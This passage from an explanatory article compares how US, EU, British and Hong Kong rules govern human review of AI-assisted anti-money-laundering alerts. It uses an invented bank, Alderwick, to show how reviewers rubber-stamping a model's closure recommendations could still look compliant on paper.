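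The new guidance, which is mostly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, recommends comparing a model's output with what happened. For a screen, that would include looking for missed cases. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge" by experts who have the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. The agencies do not treat the guidance as enforceable and will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of the law or an unsafe practice.

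The guidance covers the statistical model that scores payments at a bank like Alderwick, but not simple fixed rules or generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. It therefore excludes the language model that recommends closing an alert and drafts the reason, even though that tool is the most likely to sway a reviewer. The agencies still expect banks to decide for themselves which controls suit such tools. The OCC said in its announcement that the three agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

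Even for covered models, the guidance addresses the model rather than how people review its output. A bank could validate its risk score thoroughly and never learn that reviewers close the resulting alerts without reading them.

### New York's Part 504

New York's Part 504, a binding state regulation, covers alerts in more detail than the federal rules do. It requires a bank to set out how staff investigate alerts, how the bank decides which ones to report, who is responsible for that decision and how they record it. The bank must also fund its monitoring programme and have qualified people to run it and review alerts. It must test the system's data, detection logic and output both before and after the system goes live.

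Each year the board or senior officers must also certify compliance. Standard Chartered's *New York State DFS Rule 504* (2017) describes the certification as a finding that they have taken all necessary steps to confirm compliance. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *New York Mandates Economic Sanctions Compliance Program*, warned that a breach might lead to penalties under state banking and penal laws, including for filing a false statement.

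Part 504 does not apply to national banks, federal savings associations, or out-of-state US banks with branches in New York, according to the analytics firm CRISIL. If Alderwick had a national charter, it could follow the rule as good practice but would not have to.

Having to sign gives a senior officer a personal reason to ask questions. The officer depends on reports to know which questions to ask, and Part 504 doesn't require those reports to include an estimate of missed cases.

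### The European Union protects the customer more than it catches the miss

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

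These duties usually won't apply to a bank's laundering screen. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, but it does not include a private bank's search for money laundering. A system that scored customers for both laundering and credit could be covered. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for the listed uses until December 2027 at the latest.

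Article 76 of the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets firms make decisions using AI and other automated processes. But it requires "meaningful human intervention" when a firm takes on, refuses or drops a customer, refuses or carries out a one-off transaction, or changes how closely it checks a customer. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, unless it concerns a report of suspicious activity.

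That list does not include closing an alert. If an EU bank's software had wrongly closed the importer's alert, Article 76 would not have required anyone to review it unless the closure also changed how closely the bank checked the importer.

Data-protection law also focuses on decisions that affect the customer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Freezing an account could qualify. Closing an alert does not change the customer's situation. If the customer is laundering money, closing the alert may harm the victims of the crime, but Article 22 gives them no rights over the launderer's file.

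Supervisors have been stricter about poor use of software. The European Banking Authority (EBA) reported in 2025 that more than half of the serious compliance failures in its database involved the improper use of compliance technology, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Automating Financial Crime Compliance*. The EBA blamed poor expertise and oversight. In 2022, the Dutch bank bunq won a court case against its supervisor's ban on using AI for AML monitoring. In 2025, the supervisor fined it €2.6 million for failings that included weak follow-up of alerts. Bunq has reportedly objected to the fine. The two decisions are compatible because a bank may be free to use AI and still investigate its alerts badly.

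### Britain and Hong Kong

British law places the duty to report on individuals as well as firms. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank employees can commit an offence by failing to report money laundering that they know about, suspect or have reasonable grounds to suspect. They usually report to a nominated officer, who decides whether to tell the authorities. A reviewer or other employee who neither knew nor suspected has a defence if the employer never gave them the required training.

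The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. Those rules make a named senior manager responsible for each important area of a bank, and that manager can face action for failing to take reasonable steps. British fines in this field have mostly concerned gaps in what the software checked. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, Metro Bank's system failed to monitor more than 60 million transactions worth over £51 billion, and Starling Bank screened customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list for years.

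In the English case *Tonzip Maritime v 2Rivers*, a shipowner made the opposite mistake. It refused to unload a Russian company's cargo after screening alerts suggested a link to a sanctioned person. The court found the refusal speculative because the owner had not properly considered documents about who controlled the company. The dispute concerned a clause in a shipping contract, so the judgment doesn't define a bank's duty to report, but it does show a court refusing to accept an alert as a substitute for reviewing the documents.

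Hong Kong law requires anyone who knows or suspects that property comes from serious crime to disclose it. The duty depends on what the person actually thought, so a reviewer who never opened the file faces less legal risk than under the British test. In its AML guideline, the HKMA expects a reporting officer to assess staff reports and decide which to pass on. Its 2019 AI principles make the board and senior management accountable for what their systems do. Raymond Chan repeated in a 2026 speech that banks must take responsibility for AI, but the speech created no new duty.

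### What makes human involvement meaningful

European data-protection authorities explain the requirements for human review most fully in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR. They say a firm can't avoid the rule by adding a token human step. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

Good reviewers can still lack the authority to enforce their decisions. At EagleBank, an American bank, compliance staff tried to close the accounts of favoured clients who were running a cheque fraud. Two top executives repeatedly overruled them, according to Gibson Dunn, and in 2026 the bank agreed to pay about $9.7 million in fines and forfeiture. An audit of only the compliance team's decisions would have found that the team was doing its job.

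The guidelines don't set a minimum review time, but reviewers need time to consider all the data. Alderwick's reviewers had the power to reject the AI's recommendation and had once been competent enough to do so, but with 13 minutes per alert, they could no longer read the file.

The EU's highest court went further in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, about a German credit agency whose scores lenders used to decide on loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, if a bank's staff almost always dropped a customer when a vendor's score was high, the score might count as the decision even if staff signed off on each case. A high rate of agreement with the score wouldn't prove that on its own.

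Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act also allows more automated decisions than the GDPR does, provided that people can contest them and ask for a human to step in.

### Four questions compared

| | United States | European Union | Britain | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person decide? | No express federal rule. New York banks must name who decides on reports | For refusing or dropping customers, from July 2027. Not for closing alerts | A nominated officer decides on reports. Not for closing alerts | A reporting officer decides on reports. Not for closing alerts |
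| Must that person have time and competence? | Training required, and qualified staff in New York. No minimum time | Competence is part of "meaningful". No minimum time | Training required. No minimum time | Training expected. No minimum time |
| Must the firm measure misses? | Independent testing, but no missed-case rate | Audit where the firm's size warrants it, but no missed-case rate | The same as in the EU | Independent audit expected, but no missed-case rate |
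| Who answers for failure? | The bank, sometimes its officers | The firm and its responsible managers | The firm, a senior manager, and staff who fail to report | The bank and its senior management, and staff who fail to report |

The third row is the weakest everywhere. Regulators punish banks for missed cases without generally requiring them to estimate how many they miss.

Regulators have a reasonable case for not setting a required catch rate. FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, and a required rate would push banks towards easy test cases. Requiring banks to run blind samples and show the results to their boards, without setting a target, would avoid most of that problem.

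### How Alderwick could comply on paper

Suppose an examiner visits Alderwick at the end of the fourth quarter and asks for the usual documents. Everything in the middle column is invented for this example and is true within it.

| What the examiner asks for | What Alderwick shows | What the document leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that people decide | A reviewer's name on all 23,760 decisions a month | Reviewers agreed with the AI on 98% of them |
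| Evidence of enough staff | A backlog of 500, less than a day's work | Reviewers spend 13 minutes per alert instead of 30 |
| Training records | A certificate for each of the 44 reviewers | They caught one of the 20 planted cases that the AI got wrong |
| Independent testing | 200 closed files, each with a complete note | Nobody reinvestigated them |
| Accountability | A statement signed by a senior officer | The officer saw the backlog but not the planted-case results |

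This would not make Alderwick's review lawful. If a missed case came to light, the bank could still have had "reason to suspect", and FinCEN states that its proposal does not permit "paper programs" that meet the technical requirements without detecting crime. But the examiner would have to find the missed cases first, and none of these documents would help with that.

It would be better for the examiner to pick 30 closures at random, ask for the log of which documents the reviewer opened and how long each review took, and have someone reinvestigate the five quickest. This takes about a day. Thirty files are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but they are enough to show whether reviewers are reading them.

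Reviewers may be the people most likely to expose such a process. According to Gibson Dunn, FinCEN proposed a rule in April 2026 to formalise whistleblower rewards of up to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. Compliance and audit staff could qualify after a 120-day wait, which gives the bank time to examine the problem and report it first.
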